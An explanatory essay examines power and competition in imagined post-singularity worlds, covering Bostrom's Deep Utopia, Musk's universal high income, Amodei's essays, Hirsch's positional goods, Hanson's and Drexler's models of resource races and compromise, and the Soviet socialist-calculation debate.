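# Political power and competition in post-singularity scenarios

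## What do visions of a post-singularity world say about power?

A post-singularity scenario describes the world after a singularity, a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast and so far that society changes in ways ordinary forecasting cannot predict. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had used the word for the point towards which accelerating technical progress seemed to be heading. In the 1960s another mathematician, Irving John Good, described the mechanism that most later writers have in mind: a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one again. These were extrapolations, as O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, but people repeated them so often that they came to sound like prophecy.

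Most people who have described life after a singularity expect great wealth. They say less about who would rule, who would own the machines, and what would happen to people who wanted something else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the work people do. Definitions vary, and Google's (2025) covers only cognitive tasks, requiring a system to match humans at most of them. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. At the end of 2026, the strongest systems outperform specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but no company has shown one that can do nearly every job. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that AGI might be just a few years away (excerpted in Reece, 2026).

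An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals intended by its principals, meaning whoever it works for. The definition doesn't specify who that is, so a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks in Dagens' *The ethical battle behind the race to build smarter AI* who has the right to choose the principles that go into an AI. O'Sullivan complains that the field now treats alignment as an engineering problem and has lost sight of the political one.

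Power here means the ability to get an outcome that others would prefer to prevent. Much of it comes from having a good outside option, which is what a party gets if no agreement is reached. The better that option is, the more the party can demand. For example, in November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. The board had the formal right to do so. But Microsoft, which financed the company and supplied its computing, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and employees threatened to leave in large numbers. The board had no company without them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. O'Sullivan cites this as proof that capital outranks stated ideals. It also shows that formal authority gives little power when the people under it can leave.

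Ordinary workers have some bargaining power because they can strike or change jobs. If machines did all the work, workers would have no labor to withhold.

Hopeful visions of a post-singularity world depend mainly on three assumptions: that abundance will end conflict, that a benevolent agent will coordinate everyone, or that the powerful will choose to cooperate. Few authors rely on only one. The most thorough book on the subject needs none of them because its author assumes a good outcome from the start.

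### Politics set aside

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the dangers of superintelligent machines widely known. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) instead supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and then make good use of it. Human labour and all other practical effort become obsolete, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and people can redesign their own nature. Bostrom asks what the point of living would then be.

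Older utopias were mostly about government. Scarcity and illness persist in them, but the state distributes goods fairly and everyone gets good care. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom calls these utopias shallow and considers what comes after them. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, includes political challenges among those humanity has already overcome when the book's question arises.

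Bostrom can reasonably assume that governance goes well, just as an economist can assume full employment to study trade. He is not claiming that governance will be easy, and the assumption is a problem only if readers mistake it for a finding.

Some political questions remain even so. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without rescue machines, where someone climbing Everest runs a real risk of death. In a review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, the reviewer imagines a climber at the bottom of a crevasse who shouts that he has changed his mind. Engineering can't settle whether the law should allow zones where no prearranged word will summon help. Some authority has to decide, and people who dislike the decision have to live with it. The reviewer says the book "barely touches on" politics, and suggests that politics might be one of the things left to give life meaning.

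The economist Robin Hanson rejects the premise of Bostrom's utopia, which he describes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, as people much like Bostrom enjoying total peace, vast wealth and permanent control of machines far abler than they are. He finds it "quite unlikely" that this would last, but he offers no estimate and little argument, so this is a considered hunch. His stronger objection is that the wishes Bostrom sets out to satisfy are those of a Western academic, and that the book has little on honour, enjoying the defeat of one's enemies, or having vast numbers of descendants. Such wishes, unlike the wish to climb Everest, can set people against each other, because two people cannot each conquer the other and families that multiply without limit will eventually want the same land. A utopia is therefore peaceful partly because its author has chosen inhabitants whose wishes are compatible.

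### Enough for everyone

Abundance means output so large that meeting everyone's material needs would cost almost nothing. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In a post on 17 April 2026, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he wrote that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI was a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheques. The word "high" distinguishes it from universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers necessities.

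Musk denies that the cheques would cause inflation. In a video described in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income and Deflation*, he argues from the ratio of goods to money. If the government doubled the money in circulation while machines multiplied output tenfold, there would be a fifth as much money per unit of goods. Prices would then fall to about a fifth of their previous level, provided people kept spending at the same pace. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the general level of prices. It leaves open who would set the size of the cheques and who would qualify for them, questions that International Business Times goes on to raise.

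A user of X, Musk's social network, asked what would determine who gets the penthouse if money means nothing. Musk replied that everyone could have one because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. At the White House on 29 September, Musk stood beside President Trump and predicted an "age of abundance", saying that everyone in the world would have better medical care than anyone present. When a reporter called back that people without jobs would not, Musk answered that jobs had always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

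In both exchanges someone asks who will get what, and Musk answers with how much there will be. That may be enough for medicine, since the order in which patients are treated matters little if there are plenty of robot surgeons. But it does not address who would control the supply. Readers commenting under a post raised this question, though their comments are not research. One reader quoted by NDTV wrote that power would lie in owning the AI and the robots, and another wondered how long it would be before somebody used the income to control the people who lived on it.

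Reason makes the opposite objection to the plan. It argues that people will keep a comparative advantage over machines, so some tasks will still be worth leaving to humans even when machines are better at everything, if only because people like dealing with people. The cheques would then tempt people out of work unnecessarily. If this is right, workers keep some bargaining power and the political problem shrinks. But the argument depends on lasting demand for human company, and Musk is betting that demand won't last.

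The British writer Aaron Bastani imagines a similar world from the left. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that automation, solar power, gene editing and asteroid mining are driving the cost of labour, energy, health and raw materials towards zero, and that markets are poorly suited to such a world because they ration scarce things. But he does not expect the abundance to be shared automatically. Unlike Musk, he identifies an opponent, the owners who can keep cheap things scarce through patents and monopolies, and a plan for defeating them. He wants a popular movement to win elections and provide housing, transport, health care and education as free public services.

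### A benevolent machine in charge

When his questioner pressed him about the penthouse, Musk recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as "the best imagining of how it will be". The Culture is a civilisation of vast orbital habitats and starships whose people do not depend on money. Barchart's *Elon Musk Says 'Everyone Can Have a Penthouse if They Want'* describes it as a world in which machines have all but abolished scarcity. AI systems called Minds also manage the complex business behind daily life. They are far more intelligent than the human citizens, and they are fond of them because Banks chose to write them that way. The Culture's peace depends at least as much on the character of the Minds as on the quantity of goods.

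A reader who takes the Culture as a model has therefore switched, perhaps without noticing, to assuming an agent wise and kind enough to coordinate everyone. Such an agent also appears in discussions of Bostrom. One of the settings that Astral Codex Ten suggests for deep utopia is a world run by a benevolent superintelligence that has moved everyone into a virtual universe. The best-known attempt to say what such an agent should aim at is "coherent extrapolated volition", AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Without an account like this, calling the agent "benevolent" only obscures the question Gabriel raises about who chooses.

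*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also ends with the Culture. Amodei doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of working out what an economy should produce without market prices, and he thinks governments should not hand economic policy to one even if it could. Yet one of his guesses at how people might live once their labour has no market value is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to humans according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He adds that this judgement would ultimately derive from human values. People would still depend on an allocator much more capable than they are, roughly as they do under the Culture's Minds.

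### Powerful people who choose to cooperate

Amodei's main argument is different, and he is more candid about politics than most optimists. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He rejects a singularity that transforms the world in days, because running experiments and building hardware take time. In the five to ten years after such AI arrives, he expects great gains in health and, with less confidence, in the economies of poor countries.

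Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI favours democracy and peace as it favours health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it can give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. A good outcome therefore depends on what people with power do. He argues that democracies must gain the upper hand and then offer other countries a share of the benefits, and that citizens must demand access to new treatments and governments must respond. He hopes that dissidents everywhere will carry an AI adviser that their rulers cannot block. He admits that he has no clear answer for the economy after human labour. A large basic income might be a small part of the answer, but exploitative arrangements are also possible. Like Bostrom, Amodei acknowledges what he has assumed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay, describes the earlier one as a dream of a civilisation where the risks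 "had been addressed", and says it is deeply unclear whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

Amodei ends with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture visits a brutal empire that picks its rulers through an intricate game, and beats the emperor at it. He takes the story to illustrate a real tendency for fairness and cooperation to win in the long run, because they are the sum of many small decisions that are hard to argue with. This is hard to reconcile with his chapter on governance, which lists occasions when people expected just that and were wrong. At the start of the twentieth century they thought war was behind them, and around the start of the twenty-first American policymakers thought trade would liberalise China. The chapter deserves more weight than the ending because it draws on history rather than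 a novel.

Altman's hopes also rest on choices by those in charge. Basu's *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* quotes both his wish for AGI to let humanity "maximally flourish" and his warning of "massive risks". He has backed basic income and has also floated a "Universal Basic Compute", a plan to give Americans a share in what AI produces, according to Semafor's *Musk pitches 'universal high income'*. A share would put people in a stronger position than a basic income that somebody else sets every year, because it is a claim on AI's output and grows with that output, provided that the companies running the data centres keep honouring the claim.

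Musk, Amodei and Altman all run companies that build AI, and O'Sullivan sees talk of superintelligence as a strategy for power. He argues that it presents a few executives as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps them attract capital and escape regulation. Such a motive would not make their predictions false, and Amodei partly concedes the criticism when he writes that it is dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world. Still, when reading their visions, it is useful to look for where their own firms would have to give something up.

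Other writers prefer to postpone choosing a final destination. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want. He proposes a pragmatic, humble and hopeful utopianism that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century, when several of the worst governments had utopian visions. His essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. Its essays do not represent Google's official view. The research organisation Forethought goes further and sets utopia aside in favour of "viatopia", a good position from which to decide later. One version is the "long reflection", in which people in a stable world, safe from calamity, take their time to debate what a good life is.

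That is an attractive idea but a demanding one for the powerful, because any group that already knows what it wants has to wait while everyone else thinks. Timing is also a problem for Hassabis. In the post excerpted by Reece, he asks what economic models and values people will want in a "post-scarcity world", but he puts these questions after the hard technical ones. By the time the technical questions are answered, somebody will control the systems and will have a better alternative to agreement than anyone else in the discussion.

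### Four tests

Saying that "we" or "society" will decide does not identify who holds power unless there is a procedure for turning many people's wishes into one binding choice. Under Musk's plan, the decision-maker is at least clear, because the federal government issues the cheques. In the Culture, the Minds make most of the decisions.

Who can refuse matters just as much. Amodei worries about people who opt out of AI's benefits, and thinks it would be wrong to coerce them. Refusing a whole social order is harder than refusing a medicine, because it requires somewhere else to go and something to live on. A person whose only income is a government payment may have neither.

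Any such arrangement also needs something to enforce it once the stronger side would gain by breaking it. OpenAI's board had written authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days. A law can protect a universal income only until the legislature repeals it. If a benevolent superintelligence rules, the scenario assumes that nothing is stronger, so its subjects rely on it staying benevolent.

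Finally, the visions differ in how they deal with rivals, who may be other firms, other states, or people whose aims do not fit. Cheques from the US government would not reach people in other countries, although Musk promised better medicine to everyone in the world. Bostrom supposes that there are no rivals, Bastani plans to outvote them, and Amodei plans to get ahead of them and then buy them off. Banks's Culture is the gentlest of these worlds, but even it has a covert service, called Special Circumstances. In *The Player of Games*, that service arranges the hero's journey in order to bring down the empire, and hides this purpose from him until the end.

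## Would abundance end conflict over resources?

The X user who asked who would get the penthouse may have meant something different by the word than Musk did. The question followed a remark, quoted by NDTV, that if everybody has a billion dollars, nobody really does. A penthouse is partly a large, bright, well-finished flat, and robots could build one for every household. It is also the top flat in a particular building on a particular street. Musk's answer doesn't work for that position, because a tower has only one top floor, and if every household had its own tower, the view would mostly be of other towers.

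A rich enough economy could supply everyone with much of what people now quarrel over, including food and medicine. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent health care. The cash alone would require a world economy about fifty times the size of today's, which growth of 30% a year would produce in roughly fifteen years. A sufficiently rich state could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income, so ending poverty would depend mainly on whether the state gave anything at all, rather than on how generous it was.

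### What growth cannot multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch asked why growth disappoints people who already have plenty. He distinguished material goods, which better machines can produce in ever larger amounts, from "positional goods", a term he coined. Economists now mostly use the term for goods whose value depends on having more or better than others, so producing more cannot make them abundant for everyone. Hirsch never defined it precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs a wider meaning that covers all scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased much without lowering their quality.

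The supply of a good can be fixed for several reasons. Nobody can paint another Rembrandt or create another Grand Canyon. A status symbol loses its value when everyone has one. An undiscovered beach loses its appeal when enough people find it, even if the beach itself hasn't changed.

Hirsch described what happens when too many people want something whose supply is fixed. If anyone may use it, it becomes crowded. If it has an owner, the richest bidder gets it. If it is a good job, employers raise their requirements, and candidates spend more years on qualifications while competing for the same number of posts, which can leave everyone worse off. Economic growth does not ease this competition. Suppose ten families bid for one house on a headland, and all their incomes rise a thousandfold. The price also rises about a thousandfold, and the same family buys the house.

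Political authority is scarce in the same way. A law either permits something or forbids it, and only one side of the argument can win. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, Hirsch includes leadership among the desires that no amount of growth can satisfy. People could found more organisations to create more leaders, but each would have fewer followers. Security is also relative. A state is safe if its defences can stop its rivals' weapons, so a thousandfold increase in both sides' arsenals might not make either safer.

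Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but considers Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a place at Harvard, but people can often find substitutes, such as another coast or another university. A discussion paper from Statistics Norway, *Are there social limits to growth?*, also disputes Hirsch's prediction that status will matter more as societies grow richer. People with plenty of material goods might be expected to spend more on rank, but when everyone bids for it the price rises, which may discourage them at least as much. So theory alone gives no reason to expect more status-seeking in a richer world.

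Many of these contests are also harmless. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, predicts that land on Earth and authentic old artefacts will soar in value as humanity spreads through space, but it doesn't consider unequal ownership of prestige goods a particularly malign kind of inequality. That view is easier to accept for paintings than for a holy city that two peoples claim or for the power to make laws, where the losers have to live under the winners' decisions.

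### How long growth could last

Growth in material output will also have to slow eventually. If output grew by 30% a year for 200 years, it would multiply by about 6 × 10²². *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at around 10²², and Bostrom and colleagues give a lower figure of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Even with the higher count, output would equal several of today's world economies for every reachable star.

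The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. But if energy use rose in step with economic output, an economy growing 30% a year would need all of that energy in less than 120 years. By year 200 it would need about three billion suns. The galaxy has enough stars, but only about a hundred thousand are within 200 light years of Earth, and nothing could travel farther than that in 200 years. Even getting 20,000 times as much value from each unit of energy would postpone the limit by less than 40 years.

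The calculation shows that rapid growth in anything made of matter and energy is temporary. After that growth ends, a party that wants much more matter or energy has to take it from someone else or get to unclaimed resources first. Life could still keep getting better, because some improvements, such as better novels, may need no extra energy.

### Why things would still have prices

Even if the general level of prices fell as Musk predicts, relative prices would remain. A relative price is how much of one thing a person must give up to get another. Energy that runs one person's virtual world cannot also run another's. As long as several parties hold resources and are free to trade, they will ask for something in return for what others want, and their rate of exchange is a price even if nobody uses money.

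Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons why groups would still trade after superintelligence. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others might want to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some might care most about our own solar system, while others might not mind where their resources were. Impatient groups could buy early access to resources from patient ones. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, so cautious groups could sell their claims to it to groups more willing to take the risk. Investors also trade today because they disagree about the future, but they would disagree less if they had equally good advisers.

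A single owner of everything could do without market prices, but it would still have to choose between uses. Several owners could use prices to decide peacefully who gets what, provided they accept who owned what to begin with. Prices can't do this for resources nobody owns yet, because there is no seller.

### A race for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens when resources belong to whoever arrives first. Hanson mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but he also offers the model as a possible guide to humanity's descendants.

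Space in the model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A craft called a "seed" lands at an oasis and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then uses its resources to launch more seeds, many of which are lost on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. Colonists want different things, and no central authority controls them.

Each colony has to decide when to launch and what to launch. If it waits, it can afford more seeds, but the next generation starts later. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, so it can send fewer of them. Let R be the resources available at launch, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the front, where every oasis is still free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is then:

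G = R / (C × A)

Suppose G is 2 for the leading colonists, so their numbers double every generation. Some of them could launch a little earlier, or put more resources into faster seeds, and still found more than one new colony each. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This can repeat as long as G is above 1. It stops only when the leaders are moving as fast as they can while just replacing themselves. On average, one seed from each oasis then survives, so a colony that launched a million seeds would expect to lose 999,999.

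This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it, because colonists who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and the descendants of those who kept moving reach the next oasis. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks represent resources that support growth too slow to be worth a colonist's time.

Abundance does not end this race. If better technology multiplied R by 1,000, G would jump to 1,000 at first. Some colonists would then use the surplus to make their seeds faster, and competition would push G back down to 1. Richer oases therefore make the race faster, at least until the seeds approach the speed of light.

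In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes our descendants' behaviour depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The result is conditional, and nobody has observed such a colonization race. Hanson says future work should consider property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies.

Sandberg doubts that so much would go to waste. If spacecraft can cross between galaxies in one flight, expansion takes few generations, so selection has little time to work. The resources needed to reach very high speeds are also small compared with the space they open up. A patient group that stuck to its plan might even race as hard as anyone else, then turn to its own purposes once the frontier had moved on.

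Even if space holds plenty for everyone, the race to claim it would have winners and losers. In Sandberg's analysis, when two technologically mature groups start together and can see each other's preparations, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. Sandberg assumes that it keeps what it claims, because an owner could destroy a system's resources before an invader could use them. He also warns of major waste if groups spread beyond the reach of enforcement without first agreeing on good ground rules.

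### Why compromise might beat victory

The best case for optimism comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous gains could make rivals prefer a fair division to trying to win. He calls outcomes in which all parties gain hugely "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

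The argument relies on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have a lot. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which makes every doubling of resources equally valuable. Take two parties who each have half of a pie. If the pie grows 1,000-fold and they keep equal shares, each gains ln 1000, or about 6.9 units of utility. A party that took 90% would gain about 7.5, only 0.59 more, and the other party would still have 200 times what it started with. If the pie grew by only 50%, each party would gain 0.41 from equal shares, while a party that took 90% would gain 0.99. The other party would then have less than a third of what it started with.

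Taking 90% instead of half is worth the same 0.59 in both cases, so growth does not reduce the gain from greed. It does increase how much a greedy party has to lose, which is why Drexler stresses that greed brings risk. Suppose an attempt to take 90% either succeeds or starts a conflict that wipes out the growth and leaves both parties with what they had at the start. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which the attempt would still be worthwhile on average.

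| What the party values | Pie grows by 50% | Pie grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, with logarithmic utility | 59% | 8% |
| Resources, with every unit worth the same | 71% | 44% |
| Only its share of the pie | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |

A party with logarithmic utility would be tempted by the gamble without growth, but huge growth makes it foolish. A party that values every unit equally would still accept a large risk. Growth doesn't affect the decision of a party that cares only about its share, because it has half of the total whether or not the growth happens.

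The calculation also assumes that conflict destroys wealth. If failure meant only that the other side took 90%, a party with logarithmic utility would accept up to a 27% risk of failure, however much wealth was at stake. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when fighting would be ruinous, and weaker if one side could win quickly and with little destruction.

In a 2024 article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler says it is important that the parties face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion. Growth of 1,000-fold equals about seventeen rounds of 50% growth, and parties that looked only one round ahead would face the tempting odds in the left-hand column every time.

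Drexler also admits that logarithmic utility is not quite realistic, since most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than one of $100 million. If anything, this strengthens his argument, because if extra wealth matters even less to the rich than the formula implies, half of a vast supply of resources is almost as good as all of it.

Relative status is a bigger difficulty. Drexler answers that people could keep their places in the ranking while everyone became rich. In his 2018 talk, the billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy those already near the top, but it offers nothing to anyone who wants to overtake them. In the article, he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". He also maintains that unequal parties could be secure from one another if they had good enough defences, but he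 leaves a full examination of security for elsewhere. If defences cannot be made reliable, even a party with no interest in status has to care about its share of resources, because a much richer neighbour could be dangerous.

### What the powerful would want

Abundance could remove most of the reasons to fight over resources if people mainly want them for their own comfort, but not if enough powerful people want rank, control over others, or as much of the universe as possible.

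Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that typical people value additional power less the more of it they have. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a reasonable guess about most people, but they offer no measurements. Those who end up running governments and AI companies may also be less easily satisfied, since they have already competed hard for power.

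There is some evidence that ordinary people care about relative position. In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half of the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents all came from one American university, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would sacrifice in practice. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), an essay on Hirsch, quotes the older claim that people become happier when they grow richer than others, but that whole Western societies have not become happier as they grew richer. Economists have since disputed the claim about whole societies. None of this research involved people with a thousand times today's wealth, so the findings may not apply to them.

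Great wealth might change what people want. Forethought suggests that once people have satisfied their ordinary desires, they will turn to the ones that take longest to satisfy. Someone with every house and medicine they could use might start wanting to fill galaxies with their descendants or followers of their religion. For such a goal, twice the resources could be twice as good, which puts that person in the middle row of the table. This is conjecture, but it gives a reason to agree on a division early, while many people would still be content with a tiny share.

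Even people with unlimited wants may gain from cooperating. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who each value simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as other happy, flourishing lives, and who do not care about simulations of anyone else. If a million such people act separately, each spends everything on simulations of themselves. If they all agree to fund flourishing lives instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them 1,000 times better off. But each would do better still by spending their own resources on simulations of themselves while the others fund flourishing lives, so the agreement needs enforcement.

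Two people who both want to rule the same population can't make a comparable bargain. A few such people may be enough to bring the conflict back, because anyone who would be content with half has to guard against a rival who wants everything.

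## Why did central planning fail?

A single authority that owned everything could end the competition for resources by deciding who gets what. The closest governments have come is central planning, in which one authority allocates an economy's resources by instruction instead of through market prices. The Soviet Union used it from the end of the 1920s until shortly before its collapse in 1991. For most of that time, economists argued about whether any planner could know enough to allocate resources well. Historians who have since read the Soviet government's files say another difficulty was that the officials running the plan competed with one another over it.

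### The argument about prices

Otto Neurath, a Viennese economist and philosopher, studied war economies and helped run Austria's during the First World War. He thought a peacetime government could also plan from what it had and what people needed, without using money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, Neurath wanted statisticians to record how people ate, lived, worked and fell ill. Experts would draw up several complete plans, and the people's representatives would compare them as wholes and choose one. He compared this to the captain of a battleship, who weighs fuel, guns and food against each other without asking what they cost. In March 1919 he became head of Bavaria's central planning office, but the revolution there collapsed within two months.

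The most influential reply came from another Viennese economist, Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises accepted that a socialist state could find out what its citizens wanted. If it gave them coupons for cigars and cigarettes, citizens would swap the coupons, and the exchange rate would show how much they valued each good. But the state would own all the steel, machines and coal mines. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no prices, and the state could not compare the cost of different ways of producing something.

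Mises used the example of a new railway. Suppose a tunnel would save 5,000 tonnes of steel compared with a longer route round the mountain, but would take a million more hours of work. The tunnel is cheaper if a tonne of steel costs as much as 300 hours of labour, but the longer route is cheaper if it costs as much as 100 hours. In a market, those prices reflect what everyone else would pay for the steel and the workers. A state without them could still order the railway, but Mises thought it would be "groping in the dark" when it chose the route.

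Some Marxists proposed counting hours of labour instead. Mises answered with an example in which two products each take ten hours to make, including the time spent obtaining their raw material, but one contains twice as much of that material. Counting hours gives both products the same value, even if the material is scarce.

Mises showed that industrial planning without prices would be wasteful, but not how wasteful. He also admitted that calculation in money leaves some things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. Neurath's defenders can build on this. In *Calculation in Kind and Substantive Rationality*, Uebel (2018) concedes that Neurath's method cannot meet the standard of formal economic calculation in a complex industrial society, but argues that some assessments require Neurath's method.

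In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed a way for a state to have prices without private owners. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes a central planning board that sets prices. The board would announce a price for steel, and the managers of state factories would treat it as fixed. The managers would use the cheapest mix of inputs and expand production until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would lower the price if steel piled up in warehouses and raise it if steel ran short. Lange expected this trial and error to work as well as a market, without the monopolies and slumps.

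Many economists thought Lange had won the debate with Mises. Robert Heilbroner, a prominent American socialist, learned this as a student but announced in 1990 that Mises had been right. Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount this in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024). They side with Mises and reject more recent claims that artificial intelligence has solved the calculation problem.

Hayek (1945) described the knowledge problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*: a central planning board cannot gather all the facts an economy runs on, because they are scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and they are lost in statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

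Hayek thought prices let people act on facts they have never learned. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to another material. The price of that material then rises too, and its buyers adjust, though hardly any of these people need to know why tin became more expensive.

Lange's board would have to revise prices as fast as conditions changed. His rules also assume that managers already know the cheapest way to make something, but firms usually discover this by competing. It is also unclear why managers would follow the rules. Boettke and colleagues found the note "No truck with incentive talk" on the first page of the planning lectures of Evan Durbin, a British economist who favoured socialism.

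### How Soviet officials made a plan

Both sides in this debate pictured a board of experts who wanted the best for everyone and dealt directly with factories. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys research from the Stalin-era archives and describes a very different system. The Bolsheviks' first attempt at a command economy, during the civil war, had ended in economic collapse and a retreat to a mixed economy. Stalin and his allies started again in 1929 without a theoretical blueprint, as Gregory writes in *The Dictator's Orders*.

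The state planning commission, Gosplan, used "material balances". For each important product, its staff compared the expected supply with the amounts they planned to give users. If supply fell short, they had to find more of the product or cut somebody's share, and each correction upset other balances. For example, if making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel, then an extra 100 tonnes of steel for tractors requires 50 tonnes of coal, which requires 5 more tonnes of steel, and so on, until the totals settle at about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal. This calculation is easy with two products but very laborious by hand with thousands. In the early 1930s, Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery.

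Planners usually set a factory's next target a little above what it had just produced. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a good year pushed the target up and it rarely came down again. A manager typically received a large bonus for meeting the target, slightly more for beating it, and nothing for just missing it. Suppose a factory has a target of 1,000 tonnes but could make 1,100. The manager is safer making 1,010, because making 1,100 would add only a little to this year's bonus and would raise next year's target to at least 1,100, a level at which one broken machine could cost the whole bonus.

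The planners would have done better to promise not to raise targets, because managers would then have shown how much their factories could produce. But once a manager had shown this, the planners would have wanted to raise the target. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

Managers therefore hid spare capacity and hoarded workers and materials. Ministries did something similar. Gregory and Harrison report that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly giving their own factories harder ones. Ministries also withheld information from Gosplan, sometimes on grounds of national security.

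Budgets did little to restrain firms' spending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of a firm that expects the state to rescue it if it overspends. Such a firm has little reason to economise and asks for more of everything, which makes shortages worse. The state could not credibly threaten to let a steelworks fail, because the rest of the plan needed the steel. Gregory and Harrison trace soft budgets to Stalin's industrialisation drive and his inability to commit himself to financial discipline.

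When an order failed, the dictator also had trouble knowing whom to blame, a problem that the economic historian Andrei Markevich has modelled. The manager might have disobeyed, which called for punishment, or the order might have been impossible to carry out, in which case the manager needed help. From Moscow, the dictator could not always tell which had happened. Dishonest managers could therefore claim that an order had been impossible, and their dishonesty made the dictator's information even worse.

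### The plan as a bargain

Almost all the plans in the ministries' files are labeled "draft" or "preliminary". Researchers have found only one final annual plan there, for light industry in 1939. Virtually any superior could change a plan after approving it, so everyone kept negotiating. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

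Stalin put trusted colleagues in charge of the main ministries and was dismayed when they began to fight for their ministries' interests. Sergo Ordzhonikidze had led the party's campaign against disloyal managers, but he defended them after he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich stood up for the general interest while he oversaw transport for the party, then demanded more rails and investment once he was transport minister. The archives show no disagreement among the leaders after 1930 about the basic direction of policy, only fights over how to divide resources.

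Gosplan had less power in this contest than Western textbook writers used to suppose. Gregory and Harrison think Stalin kept Gosplan mainly because he needed somebody to tell him the truth. Ministers had to answer for production, so they had reasons to lie about it, while Gosplan only had to report honestly. Its leaders were still not safe. Stalin favoured Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan in the 1940s, but had him shot after rivals turned Stalin against him.

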